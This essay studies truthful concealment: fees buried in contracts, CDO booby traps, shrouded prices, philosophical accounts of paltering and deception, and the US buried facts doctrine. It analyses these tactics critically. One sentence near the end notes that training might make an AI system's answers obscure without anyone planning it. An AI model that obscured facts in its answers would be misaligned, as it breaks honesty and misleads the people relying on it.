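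*Lazy Prices* is strong evidence that readers miss disclosed facts, but it doesn't show that companies meant them to. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone, and Cohen and colleagues suggest this is partly because shareholders can sue over bad news that a company leaves out. A company would add the same warning whether it was being legally cautious or hoping that nobody would notice.

Harvard Magazine (2019) reports that Cohen and Malloy's results had been replicated several times, and that financial companies had begun to specialise in comparing documents, which should make changes like Baxter's easier to spot.

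## Measuring concealment by the cost of extracting the fact

Fog scores and similarity scores describe a document, but how well a document conceals a fact also depends on who reads it. Software that compares filings could have found Baxter's new warning in seconds, while the share price took about two months to react.

The standard measure of information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, ignores this difference. It measures how much uncertainty a message removes for someone who draws every conclusion that follows from it. Suppose a borrower knows only that a lender's fee is one of ten equally likely amounts from $100 to $1,000. The borrower's uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The silent contract removes none of it, while the plain, scattered and buried contracts each remove all of it. Shannon's measure, like Grossman's notation, therefore gives every form of disclosure the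 same score.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's theory, these messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. The theory also implies that processing a message cannot increase the information in it, so decrypting the messages adds none. By the same reasoning, an adviser who finds the fee on page 140 and copies it onto a sticky note gives the borrower no new information.

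### Measures that depend on the reader

Xu and colleagues replace Shannon's perfect reasoner with a reader who has a limited set of prediction methods, *V*. Each method *f* takes a text *x* and gives a probability for every possible fact *y*. The usable information that a text *X* provides about a fact *Y* is

*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y* without the text) − *H*_V(*Y* given *X*).

Each *H*_V is the lowest average value of −log *f*[*x*](*y*) that any method in *V* can achieve, so a lower value means better predictions. If *V* contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's measure. The usable information in an encrypted text is close to zero for ordinary readers without the key, and decryption increases it.

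If the fee is on a random page of a 200-page contract, a borrower who can read only ten pages has a 5% chance of seeing it. The contract therefore provides 5% of 3.32 bits, or 0.17 bits, of usable information, while the sticky note provides all 3.32 bits.

The formula assumes that readers use the best method in the set. If every lender put the fee on page 140, the best ten-page method would include that page, and the buried contract would get the full score. *V* would have to exclude that method to describe borrowers who don't know about this custom. Xu and colleagues also assume that readers can always ignore a text, so usable information is never negative, even for a confusing report that leaves people worse informed.

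Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the reader's computing time instead. They consider all programs that run within a time limit *T* and assign probabilities to some data *X*, and choose the program *P* that minimises

length of *P* + average of log₂(1/*P*(*X*)).

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure a reader with that much time can learn. The other term, the time-bounded entropy, measures how much still looks random to that reader.

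These quantities can differ greatly from Shannon entropy. Suppose a program expands a random 256-bit key into a million bits that look random. The output has only 256 bits of Shannon entropy, because the key determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that if such a generator is secure, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length, and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. The proof covers all readers whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length (polynomial time). It assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe.

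Finzi and colleagues also define a version for predicting one thing from another, such as a fee from a contract. Because a program's length counts against it, a complicated search method is worthwhile only for someone who will use it often. If finding the fee saves 3.32 bits per contract, a method that takes an extra 3,000 bits to describe is worthwhile for a firm that reads a thousand contracts but not for a borrower with one.

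### A working definition

Both measures describe how much a reader with a fixed budget can learn. For truthful concealment, it is more convenient to fix the fact and calculate how much effort, in time or computation, a reader needs to learn it. As a working definition, not an established one, a message conceals a fact to the extent that a given reader needs more effort to extract it from that message than from the plainest truthful message the sender could have sent.

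Suppose a borrower reads from the front at three minutes a page. The scattered contract has 20 pages, with the last of the three clauses on page 18, and the multiplication takes two minutes.

| Contract | Time to learn the fee | Excess over the plain contract |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 minutes | None |
| Scattered | 56 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Buried | 7 hours | 6 hours 57 minutes |
| Silent | Never | Unlimited |

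A lie would also belong in the last row. Truthful concealment has a finite excess cost, but for a borrower with only half an hour, the scattered and buried contracts have the same effect as an omission.

The definition doesn't require intent, so a lender can conceal a fee by accident if its lawyer is careless. It also leaves open the moral question of whether hiding a fact while disclosing it is deception.

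### Bad assets in public derivatives

In some cases, no real reader could do the work needed to extract the fact. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2012), Arora, Barak and colleagues show how this could happen with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), investments that pool many loans.

CDOs can protect buyers who know less than the seller. In an example from the magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, a bank has 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million unless the borrower defaults. The bank sells a claim to the first $80 million and keeps the rest. Buyers don't know whether the default rate is 10% or 15%. At the higher rate, the mortgages are worth $5 million less in total. But the bank takes the first losses, so if defaults are independent, the buyers' claim is worth only about $150,000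 less.

This protection can fail when a bank sells many CDOs. In Arora and colleagues' model, assets come in classes, such as loans made in one state to people with similar credit scores. In most classes, each asset has a 50% chance of default. In the rest, called "lemons", every asset defaults, and only the seller knows which classes are lemons. Each CDO pools assets from different classes and pays a fixed amount unless too many of those assets default. The seller publishes the exact contents of every CDO.

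Suppose a CDO holds 100 assets and pays unless more than 65 of them default. It fails about 0.1% of the time with no lemons, 0.2% with two, and 45% with 30. If a seller concentrates lemons in some of the CDOs, which Arora and colleagues call a booby trap, those become much riskier than buyers expect, while the others become only slightly safer.

Buyers could in principle detect the trap without knowing which classes are lemons. In the published list, a group of classes would appear together in a group of CDOs more often than chance would explain. In a diagram with a line from each class to every CDO that contains it, the trap is a dense subgraph, a patch with unusually many lines.

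A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible group of classes. Random allocation would almost never produce a trap, so finding one would show that the seller had tampered with the CDOs, and finding none would clear the seller. But if the lemons could be any 100 of 1,000 classes, there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ groups to check.

A real buyer needs a shortcut. Simple ones work if the trap is very dense, because the same classes repeatedly appear together. For less dense traps, Arora and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time method can distinguish a diagram with a trap from a random one.

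They then calculate the lemon cost, which is how much less the products pay on average when 2*n* of the *N* classes are lemons than when none are. There are *M* CDOs with *D* assets each. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| What the seller offers | Lemon cost if buyers can detect traps | Lemon cost if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | *n* | *n* |
| CDOs that pay all or nothing | *n* × *N*/(*M*√*D*) | *n* × √(*N*/*M*) |
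| CDOs that pay less as defaults increase | *n* × *N*/(*MD*) | *n* × √(*N*/(*MD*)) |
| An all-or-nothing CDO made from all-or-nothing CDOs | Close to 0 | *N*/4 |

With 100 assets per CDO and four times as many classes as CDOs, the lemon cost of all-or-nothing CDOs is about 0.4*n* for buyers who can detect traps. It is 2*n* for real buyers, who can't, so they would lose less by buying the assets directly. CDOs that pay less as defaults increase still protect real buyers, but the lemon cost is 0.2*n*, compared with 0.04*n* for buyers with unlimited computing power.

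Suspicion doesn't lead to unravelling here, because an honest seller has no simple way to prove that there is no trap. (AI systems that debate each other can face a similar problem when an argument is too hard for either side to check.) In an example from Arora and colleagues, a seller needs cash and values assets at 90% of what they will pay. A tenth of the seller's asset classes are lemons. If buyers can check for traps, their lack of information costs the seller 2.3% of what the assets would be worth without lemons. If buyers can't check and assume the worst, the loss is 8.5%, which is more than the 6.2% loss from selling the assets directly and nearly as much as the 9% from selling nothing.

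The seller omits one fact, the identity of the lemons, but the published list does disclose the trap. The plainest truthful message about the trap would name the classes and CDOs involved, and a buyer could quickly confirm it by counting. Under the working definition, the concealment is how much more work it takes to find the trap in the list than to confirm it by that count.

Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, shows how to prevent this kind of concealment. Although it is hard to check an arbitrary diagram for dense patches, mathematicians can construct diagrams that provably have none. A regulator could require sellers to use one of these, and buyers could easily verify that they had. Sellers could still choose which asset went where, but no arrangement would change the CDOs' value much. Zuckerman considers this safer than allocating assets with a scrambled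 version of the current time, since a seller could try different times until one gave a profitable result.

The main weakness of the derivatives result is its assumption about dense subgraphs. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary on the paper, calls the assumption plausible but less standard than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. *Spectral recovery of a planted triangle-dense subgraph* (2026) gives more recent evidence from a related problem. In a network of *n* points, unlimited computation can partly recover a hidden group whose size grows only with log *n*, while a broad class of efficient methods fails if the group is much smaller than √*n*.

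It would also be hard to find out whether sellers have used such traps, because there is no public record of each firm's derivative trades. In a well-known 2010 case, the SEC alleged an omission instead, claiming that Goldman Sachs and an investor who was betting against mortgages had together chosen particularly bad ones for a CDO called Abacus. The buyers did not know how Goldman had chosen the mortgages.

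### Prices that only some buyers can interpret

A seller may want to conceal a fact from some buyers but not from others. Ariel Rubinstein's *On Price Recognition and Computational Complexity in a Monopolistic Model* (1991; journal version 1993) describes a monopolist who does this by making prices complicated.

In an invented version, a product is worth either $20 or $10 to every buyer, with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. If it is worth $20, the seller wants to sell only a limited number, because further units would cost more than $20 to supply. The seller commits in advance to charging $19.60 if the product is worth $20 and, if it is worth $10, to charging $9 four times out of five and $15 otherwise. Buyers should therefore accept $9 and $19.60 but refuse $15.

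Sophisticated buyers can follow this policy, but the others can use only a single cut-off. The others gain 40 cents on average if they buy only at $9, 20 cents if they buy only at $19.60, and 10 cents if they buy at any price. They therefore buy only at $9, so only the sophisticated buyers buy at $19.60, as the seller wanted.

Rubinstein's other version splits the price into two parts. The seller might present $19.60 as $9.80 plus $9.80, and $9 as $4.50 plus $4.50. The price to avoid combines $9.80 and $4.50, in either order, so buyers should accept only when the two parts match. But less sophisticated buyers can only score each part and add the scores, and no scoring system would lead them to accept both matching offers and refuse both mixed ones. The two matching offers contain the same four scores as the two mixed ones, so their totals can't both fall below a limit that both mixed totals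 reach.

Anyone in this example can work out the total price, but it is difficult to work out what the price reveals about the product. Rubinstein doesn't claim that people actually calculate this way. Piccione and Rubinstein's *Modeling the Economic Interaction of Agents with Diverse Abilities* extends the idea to prices that fluctuate over time in a pattern only the more competent buyers or sellers recognise.

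### Hard cases

Some messages are long because no shorter one is available. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's AI model Claude, as 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Under the working definition, the length concealed nothing if Alpöge had no plainer version to release.

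The effort needed to extract a fact also depends on which fact the reader wants. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that within about a day, several independent programs had confirmed that the proof was valid. Learning why the hypothesis is true takes much more effort than learning that it is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) offers a 265-page guide that was still unfinished on November 22 and relied on thirteen unproved steps.

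A fact is barely concealed from someone who has a digital copy and knows which word to search for. If "fee" appears on 60 pages of the buried contract and each page takes 15 seconds to check, the search takes about eight minutes on average. If the lender uses a different term, the borrower again faces seven hours of reading.

Borrowers who don't suspect a fee would have to read until they came across it, so the contract conceals the fee more from them than from someone who has the same file and knows what to look for. Both would have found the fee on page 1 of the plain contract. The definition therefore covers shrouding, but it measures only the effort of finding the fee, and a borrower who expects no unpleasant surprises may not read the contract at all.

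Faster computers make some facts easy to extract but leave others out of reach. Software can read a 200-page contract in seconds, so the buried fee is hardly concealed from a borrower who uses it. But in the derivatives example, examining every group of classes on a computer a trillion times faster would still take as long as 6 × 10¹²⁷ checks take today, so only a better method would help.

Such methods could arrive suddenly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that the P versus NP question was still open in late November 2026 and that AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption. A practical method based on a proof that P = NP would expose the booby traps, because buyers can quickly check a suspected trap. A proof that P ≠ NP would not guarantee that the traps stay hidden, since the assumption about dense subgraphs could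 still be false. The cost of extracting a fact therefore depends on the methods available at the time as well as on the reader.

### Which reader and which baseline

One objection to the definition is that the result depends on which reader is chosen. A lender could claim that the scattered contract conceals nothing because a lawyer would understand it in five minutes. Measures of usable information require a similar choice, but Xu and colleagues consider making that choice explicit an advantage of their method.

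For most purposes, the relevant reader is the one who has to act on the message, with the time, tools and knowledge that person has. If many people receive the same message, reporting a range of costs is better than reporting an average. An average would hide the tactic of Rubinstein's monopolist, who sets prices that only some customers can interpret. The readers the sender expected may also matter, for example if a company writes for analysts but knows that pensioners will rely on the same document.

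The choice of baseline is harder to defend, because someone can nearly always think of a plainer message afterwards. A shortened version of the Riemann proof appeared on November 25, five days after the original. It would be unreasonable to say the original concealed the argument unless Alpöge could have produced the shorter version at the time. The baseline should therefore include only messages the sender could have written with the knowledge and resources they had then. Lenders who know their own fee can always state it in one sentence, and the senders in Jin and colleagues' secret-number experiment could have reported a single number.

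Making one fact plainer can make others harder to find. Suppose a contract has ten charges, each on its own page, and one is $400 while the others are $10 each. Whatever the order, a borrower reading from the front reads an average of 5.5 pages to reach a charge. If a charge counts as plain only when it is on page 1, every such contract conceals some of its charges.

One solution is to compare whole messages and give more weight to the facts that matter most. If charges are weighted by size, the average dollar of charges appears after 1.9 pages when the $400 charge comes first and after 9.1 pages when it comes last. The baseline is then the order with the lowest weighted average. Choosing the weights requires a judgement about what matters to the reader, which is easy for charges in dollars but much harder for side effects or legal risks. A regulator can settle the question in advance by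 prescribing a format, as Zuckerman proposes for CDOs.

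## Whether hiding a fact in plain sight is deception

A fact takes the same effort to extract whether the sender hid it on purpose or just wrote badly, but an accusation of deception usually depends on whether the sender meant to hide it. A lender accused of deceiving a borrower about the fee on page 140 can also answer that every word of the contract was true.

The argument that burying the fee is deception has two premises:

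1. To deceive people is to cause or sustain a false belief in them on purpose.
2. A lender who buries a fee does so in order that the borrower will go on believing there is none.

If both are true and the borrower signs with that belief, the lender has deceived the borrower.

The first premise is close to the usual definition. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Other definitions also include sustaining a false belief, to cover victims who would otherwise have discovered their mistake. None of these definitions requires a false statement. In Kant's example, someone tries to catch a thief by packing a bag as if going on holiday. But deception has to succeed, while a lie need not be believed, so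 a lender whose borrower finds the fee has only tried to deceive.

Against the second premise, a lender might say that it expected borrowers to miss the fee but didn't aim at this. The philosopher Thomas Carson accepts a similar defence in another case, according to *Lying and Deception*, Mahon's review of Carson's 2010 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A witness to a murder fears the killer and falsely denies having seen it. The testimony is necessary to save the witness's life, but deceiving the jury is not, so the deception is a side effect. The lender can't use this defence if moving the fee to page 140 is profitable only when borrowers overlook it. A lender that put the fee there because a regulator had fixed the order of the clauses would have a better excuse.

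### Misleading with true statements

Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary had a date with Valentino the night before, but she answers, truthfully, that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, describe a palter as having the same intention and effect as a lie, without the literal falsehood.

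In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) tested how well this works. Eighty students played landowners negotiating with a buyer who was really a research assistant. The land was worth much more for commercial development, which the buyer secretly planned. When a seller asked about this, the buyer admitted the plan, lied about it, or said truthfully that the buyer's company had only ever developed residential property.

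| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, as rated by sellers who had learned the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

None of the differences between the palter and the lie was statistically significant. People nevertheless seem to find paltering easier. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. Of those who could either tell the truth or lie, 55% lied. Of those who could either tell the truth or palter, 71% paltered, even though a palter had a 60% chance of making the sale and a lie had an 80% chance.

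Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives, of whom 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations and 21% said they lied. This survey needs more caution than the experiments. Researchers have accused a co-author, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about the origin of the paper's data, three of her four co-authors state that she helped collect data only for the executive survey, and the fourth did not know.

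A buried fee differs from these palters because the lender states the fact that the borrower gets wrong, whereas nobody could have discovered the buyer's plans by studying the sentence about residential property. But a contract can combine the two tactics. Page 1 is a palter if it truthfully gives the interest rate but is laid out as though interest were the whole price. Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that palterers who are found out can claim that they were misunderstood. This lender can also claim to have disclosed the fee on page 140.

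Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies*, recognises this kind of deception, in which people share information freely but don't point out which parts are important. His example is the energy company Enron. The reporter who first scrutinised its accounting in 2000 worked from documents that Enron had published.

### Ignorance and false belief

One objection is that a borrower who has never thought about fees doesn't believe anything false about them. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. According to the encyclopedia, Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception. The objection seems to fit Gabaix and Laibson's myopic customers exactly, since they don't think about an extra charge unless they see it.

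However, these customers can still be wrong about the total cost. Suppose the $10,000 loan lasts a year at 5% interest. A borrower who expects it to cost $500 has a false belief, even if they have never thought about a fee, because it will cost $900. The lender relies on that belief, since a borrower who knew the true cost might go elsewhere.

This answer doesn't cover a borrower who reads for half an hour, gives up, and signs without any view on whether there is a fee. Whether the lender has deceived this borrower depends on the definition of deception. In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan called deception positive when the victim gains or keeps a false belief, and negative when the victim loses a true belief or never acquires it. By their account, hiding part of a newspaper so that someone won't learn about an earthquake is negative deception. Mahon thinks it may not be deception,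 only keeping someone in the dark. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, also treats preventing people from acquiring true beliefs as separate from deception, though important.

Stokke's *Lying and Misleading in Discourse* avoids the problem by defining misleading as disrupting the attempt to discover how things are. By this definition, a lender who buries the fee misleads the unsure borrower too. But Stokke's account is about conversation and has to be stretched somewhat to cover a 200-page contract. It seems more accurate to say that the lender kept the unsure borrower in the dark, which could be just as wrong as misleading them.

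### What the reader could have done

The borrower's freedom to read the contract also doesn't clear the lender of deception, because the victims of many lies could have checked them. If the lender says "there are no fees" and hands over a contract with a fee on page 140, the lender has lied even though the borrower could check. The borrower's carelessness might affect how much sympathy or compensation they deserve, but it doesn't change what the lender was trying to do. A lender who chose page 140 because borrowers rarely get that far can't claim to have expected them to read it.

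The defence is stronger when both sides know that the reader has to search. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that it isn't deceptive to keep most of your thoughts to yourself, because everyone knows the conventions about what people leave unsaid. Similarly, if two banks' lawyers exchange a 200-page draft and spend a month reviewing it, neither side will assume that page 1 contains all the charges.

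Most borrowers are not in that position. Mahon limits reticence to information that the speaker considers irrelevant to the exchange, and a fee is plainly relevant to a loan. Borrowers may also expect the lender to follow the norms that the philosopher Paul Grice identified in ordinary conversation, such as being clear, brief and orderly. Burying a fee in a contract works best on borrowers who assume that the lender is following these norms.

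Deceivers and their victims tend to disagree about who is to blame. In an online version of the land negotiation with 98 pairs, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers rated it at 2.8 once they knew the truth. Of the buyers told to answer honestly, 20% paltered anyway. Rogers and colleagues suggest that palterers focus on the truth of their words and may think the other person should have listened more closely.

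Hiding a fact is harder to excuse when someone has asked about it directly. When people imagined misleading a buyer about a car's engine with true statements (paltering), they judged themselves less ethical if the buyer had asked about the engine. By the same reasoning, a lender who answers "Are there any fees?" with "All the terms are in the contract" is more to blame than one whose borrower never asked.

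### Deceiving and failing to help

The lender chose where to put the sentence about the fee and how many pages to put around it. This weakens another defence, that the lender only failed to point out the fee and has no duty to do a customer's reading for them. Under Chisholm and Feehan's test, a deceiver sustains a false belief if the victim would have lost it had the deceiver not acted. A lender that moves the fee from page 1 to page 140 meets this test for most borrowers, because they would have seen the fee on page 1.

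The defence works better for the silent contract, or for a lender who keeps using an old form with the fee on page 140. Chisholm and Feehan count these cases as deception too, because their definition includes allowing someone to remain mistaken. Carson is stricter, and thinks withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. For example, a tax adviser who knows about a valuable exemption and doesn't mention it deceives her client into thinking there is no way to save more.

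Mahon objects that the adviser's duty to tell the client doesn't prove that she intended the client to believe something false. She might just not have bothered to tell him. Similarly, a lender that has a duty to state its fee clearly and doesn't has broken that duty, but we would need further evidence to show that it was deceiving anyone.

### Complicated subjects and unskilled writers

A lender may need several clauses to explain a loan whose cost depends on future interest rates. If the lender couldn't have explained the loan more plainly, it hasn't hidden anything, so the second premise is false. If it could have, its reasons for not doing so matter, and a single document may not reveal them.

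A pattern across documents can be better evidence of deception than a single document. In Jin and colleagues' secret-number experiment, long reports came mostly from senders with low numbers, although every number was equally easy to state. This raises the suspicion that those senders used length to hide the number. A lender who puts every discount on page 1 and every fee near the back invites a similar suspicion.

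Suppose the lawyer who drafted the scattered contract wanted borrowers to understand it but wrote it badly. Some borrowers will end up with the same false belief as a dishonest lawyer's readers. Carson uses "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intention, so in his terms the lawyer has misled these borrowers but not deceived them. Schauer and Zeckhauser likewise exclude careless misleading from paltering. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, has a separate category for negligent falsehoods, but the lawyer has said nothing false, so his fault is closer to negligent obscurity.

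Chisholm and Feehan disagree because they think deception can be unintentional. The table compares three definitions. The second adds intended ignorance and intended omissions to the first, and the third drops the requirement of intention.

| Lender's conduct and borrower's belief | Intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief | Adding intended ignorance and omissions | Chisholm and Feehan |
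|---|---|---|---|
| Buries the fee on purpose; borrower thinks there is none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buries the fee on purpose; borrower is unsure | No, only an attempt | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the fee out on purpose; borrower thinks there is none | For Carson, if the borrower could expect to be told | Yes | Yes |
| Scatters the fee through lack of skill; borrower thinks there is none | No | No | Yes |
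| States the fee on page 1; borrower skips it and thinks there is none | No | No | Yes, taken literally |

The last row is a good reason to require intention. A lender who states the fee plainly but doesn't read it aloud has technically allowed a careless borrower to remain mistaken, yet few people would call that deception.

The same contract can become deceptive without any change to its wording. If the unskilled lawyer learns from complaints that borrowers keep missing the fee, and the lender keeps the wording because the confusion is profitable, the lender is then deliberately sustaining the borrowers' false belief. Intention matters less to regulators who judge an advertisement by its "net impression" on consumers. It is also harder to identify when training has made an AI system's answers obscure without anyone planning it.

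The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth. A consultant who pads a report with impressive paragraphs, without caring whether they are true, is a better example than the dishonest lender or the unskilled lawyer. The lender wants the sentence on page 140 to be accurate, because it is the basis for collecting the fee, and the lawyer is trying to get everything right. If the consultant's padding hides an important finding, the consultant may not have intended that. Mahon describes bullshit, in its original sense, as deception about whether the speaker cares about the truth, so the consultant could be deceiving readers about that but not about the finding.

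### Whether it is better than lying

Saul, in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading someone is no better than lying to them, other things being equal, except in very special contexts, though many people think it is less bad. In Webber's (2023) summary of the reasoning, liars and misleaders can have the same intention and cause the same harm, and both use the ordinary rules of conversation to deceive. Times Higher Education's *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*, a review of Saul's book, gives the witness box as an example of a special context. This may be because a lawyer can ask the witness a follow-up question, whereas most borrowers have nobody to do this for them.

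Clea Rees goes further and argues that misleading is generally worse than lying. She reasons that listeners have to trust both what a speaker says and what the speaker implies, and that someone who misleads exploits both kinds of trust while a liar exploits only one. Webber thinks we should generally treat lying as worse. In *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (2019), Barber argues that the debate has concentrated too much on this contrast and overlooked a broader category of dishonest speech.

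A buried fee is less harmful than a lie to borrowers who can find it with enough time, a good adviser or software, but not to those who never find it. But Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that palters do more total harm than lies, because they are harder to detect and punish, so people use them more. The same could be true of buried fees, since a lender takes less risk by burying a fee in the same 200 pages for every customer than by telling each of them there is no fee.

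## The law on buried facts and document dumping

In the United States, a true statement may not count as disclosure if the sender puts it where readers are unlikely to find it. How much this rule protects readers depends mainly on how much courts expect them to read, and courts expect far more reading from shareholders than from people opening their mail.

### The buried facts doctrine

An American company that asks its shareholders to vote must not mislead them about any important fact. Under the buried facts doctrine, a company can break this rule even when its document contains the fact, if it places the fact or splits it up in a way that would keep a reasonable shareholder from seeing what it means.

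Later courts borrowed their test from *Kas v. Financial General Bankshares*, a 1986 decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 1982, holders of one class of the bank company's shares voted on a merger that would pay them $28 a share. Two of the company's directors, Clark Clifford and Robert Altman, also worked for the buyers as lawyers, directors and officers. Irving Kas, a shareholder, complained that the proxy statement, which companies send to shareholders before a vote, had scattered the information about these roles. It described Altman on page 14, Clifford on page 15 and their law firm on page 16. Only the annexes disclosed that Clifford chaired the acquiring company's board and that Altman was its president.

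The court agreed that the two men's roles would probably matter to shareholders, and that releasing facts piecemeal isn't full disclosure. But it ruled for the company. To count as buried, facts must be so scattered that there is "some conceivable danger" of a reasonable shareholder missing how they fit together. The court saw no such danger, because the main text made the men's close ties to the buyers obvious and page 20 referred readers to the annexes.

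The proxy statement listed the directors alphabetically, which made it clear that at least half of them had some connection to the buyers. Moving Clifford and Altman into a separate passage, as Kas preferred, would have made that harder to see.

In the Third Circuit case *Werner v. Werner* (2001), minority shareholders of Werner, a family-owned ladder manufacturer, made a similar complaint about how it had disclosed a restricted stock plan. The court said a company can bury a fact by hiding it in a voluminous document or by disclosing it in pieces that a reasonable shareholder wouldn't put together. According to Casemine's *Appellate Flexibility in Securities Fraud Claims*, the court found the existing disclosures clear enough.

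The same shareholders had more success with a claim about an omission. According to the opinion in *Werner v. Werner*, some of them sold their shares back to the company in December 1996 and January 1997, after an appraisal that assumed the company would stay in the family. In October 1997, Werner signed a deal with outside investors. Minutes uncovered in another lawsuit suggested that managers had been considering a sale earlier than they had disclosed, and the court let the shareholders amend their complaint to add this allegation.

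### The Delaware cases

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has its own version of the doctrine. Its Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, first applied it in *Weingarden v. Meenan Oil* (1985). *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (Greco, 2017) reviews later cases and the 1977 federal ruling that the *Weingarden* court cited to illustrate the doctrine's purpose.

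| Case | The fact and where it was | Who won |
|---|---|---|
| *Blanchette v. Providence & Worcester* (1977, federal court) | The company's voting rules were no longer valid: footnote on the second-to-last page of a prospectus | Challenger |
| *Weingarden v. Meenan Oil* (1985) | Recent grants of stock options: pages 30 and 31 of a proxy statement | Company |
| *TCG Securities v. Southern Union* (1990) | Pending lawsuits: a footnote and an appendix | Company |
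| *Cinerama v. Technicolor* (1991) | Number of shares each director had agreed to sell: an exhibit | Company |
| *Columbia Pipeline* (2017) | A financial adviser's stake in the buyer: the adviser's own 319-page filing | Company |
| *Vento v. Curry* (2017) | A financial adviser's fee for arranging loans: two separate filings | Shareholder |

The fee in *Vento* was disclosed much like the one in the scattered loan contract. A table in one filing gave total financing fees of $14.025 million. The company had disclosed a few months earlier, about 100 pages into another filing, that an affiliate of its adviser was providing 40% of the loans. A shareholder who found both figures could multiply them to estimate the affiliate's share of the fees at about $5.6 million. The court blocked the vote because shareholders would expect to find an adviser's conflicts of interest "in plain English in one place".

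In these cases, the courts did not treat a fact as buried just because it appeared in a remote place. In *Blanchette*, the summary and main text described the voting rules without mentioning that they were invalid, so a shareholder who read only those parts would have formed a false belief. In *Vento*, nothing told shareholders to combine the two filings. By contrast, the proxy statement in *TCG* repeatedly referred readers to the appendix, and the court in *Cinerama* thought that anyone who wanted exact shareholdings would naturally look in the exhibits.

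In *Columbia Pipeline*, the court saw no serious conflict for the company to disclose, because the adviser, Goldman Sachs, owned more of its client than of the buyer. The ruling therefore does not establish that companies can rely on almost any public document.

### Why courts seldom apply it

Greco calls the buried facts doctrine "seldom-invoked". Shareholders who invoke it usually lose, partly because judges read a document as a whole and presume that a reasonable investor does the same. In *Olkey v. Hyperion 1999 Term Trust* (1996), for example, a federal appeals court dismissed claims that three funds' prospectuses had played down the risks of mortgage securities, because other passages in the same prospectuses explained those risks.

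Courts that apply this presumption treat investors as having much more time and patience than most do. Most investors seem to have missed Baxter's warning about its infusion pump, but a court would presume that they had read it as soon as it came out. But without the presumption, anyone who lost money could sue over a sentence they had skipped, and courts would have no clear way to separate good claims from bad ones. The Delaware court said in *TCG* that no "bright line test" can settle whether a fact is buried.

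Courts have also applied the test more strictly than its wording suggests. The D.C. Circuit asked whether there was a "conceivable danger" of misunderstanding, but a few sentences later ruled against Kas because it saw no "realistic danger". In *Cinerama*, the Delaware court required a "reasonable danger".

A company that leaves a fact out completely can be safer from investor lawsuits than one that discloses part of it. Langevoort (2025), in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*, criticises the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* for this reason. A Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil, and investors alleged that Macquarie had not told them how badly a new international limit on sulphur threatened that business. Macquarie's shares fell 41% when it announced the damage in 2018. The Court held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b),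 part of the main anti-fraud rule, even if the SEC required the company to disclose the fact. They can sue over a half-truth, meaning a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

Langevoort thinks Macquarie's report was a half-truth. The SEC requires companies to discuss known trends likely to affect their results, so a reader who sees two such trends will assume there isn't a third.

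Companies can also make a damaging disclosure harder to sue over by releasing it with other news. Investors who sue must show that they lost money because the truth about an earlier misstatement came out. If the company announces good earnings on the same day, it is harder to tell which news moved the share price. Langevoort cites research by Bliss, Partnoy and Furchtgott which found that bundling news this way led to more dismissals and smaller settlements.

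### The avalanche of trivial information

Penalties for leaving facts out can lead companies to disclose too much. The U.S. Supreme Court warned of this in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC and proposed to buy all of its assets. A TSC shareholder complained that the proxy statement omitted facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board. The lower court had ruled that a fact is material, meaning important enough to require disclosure, if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important.

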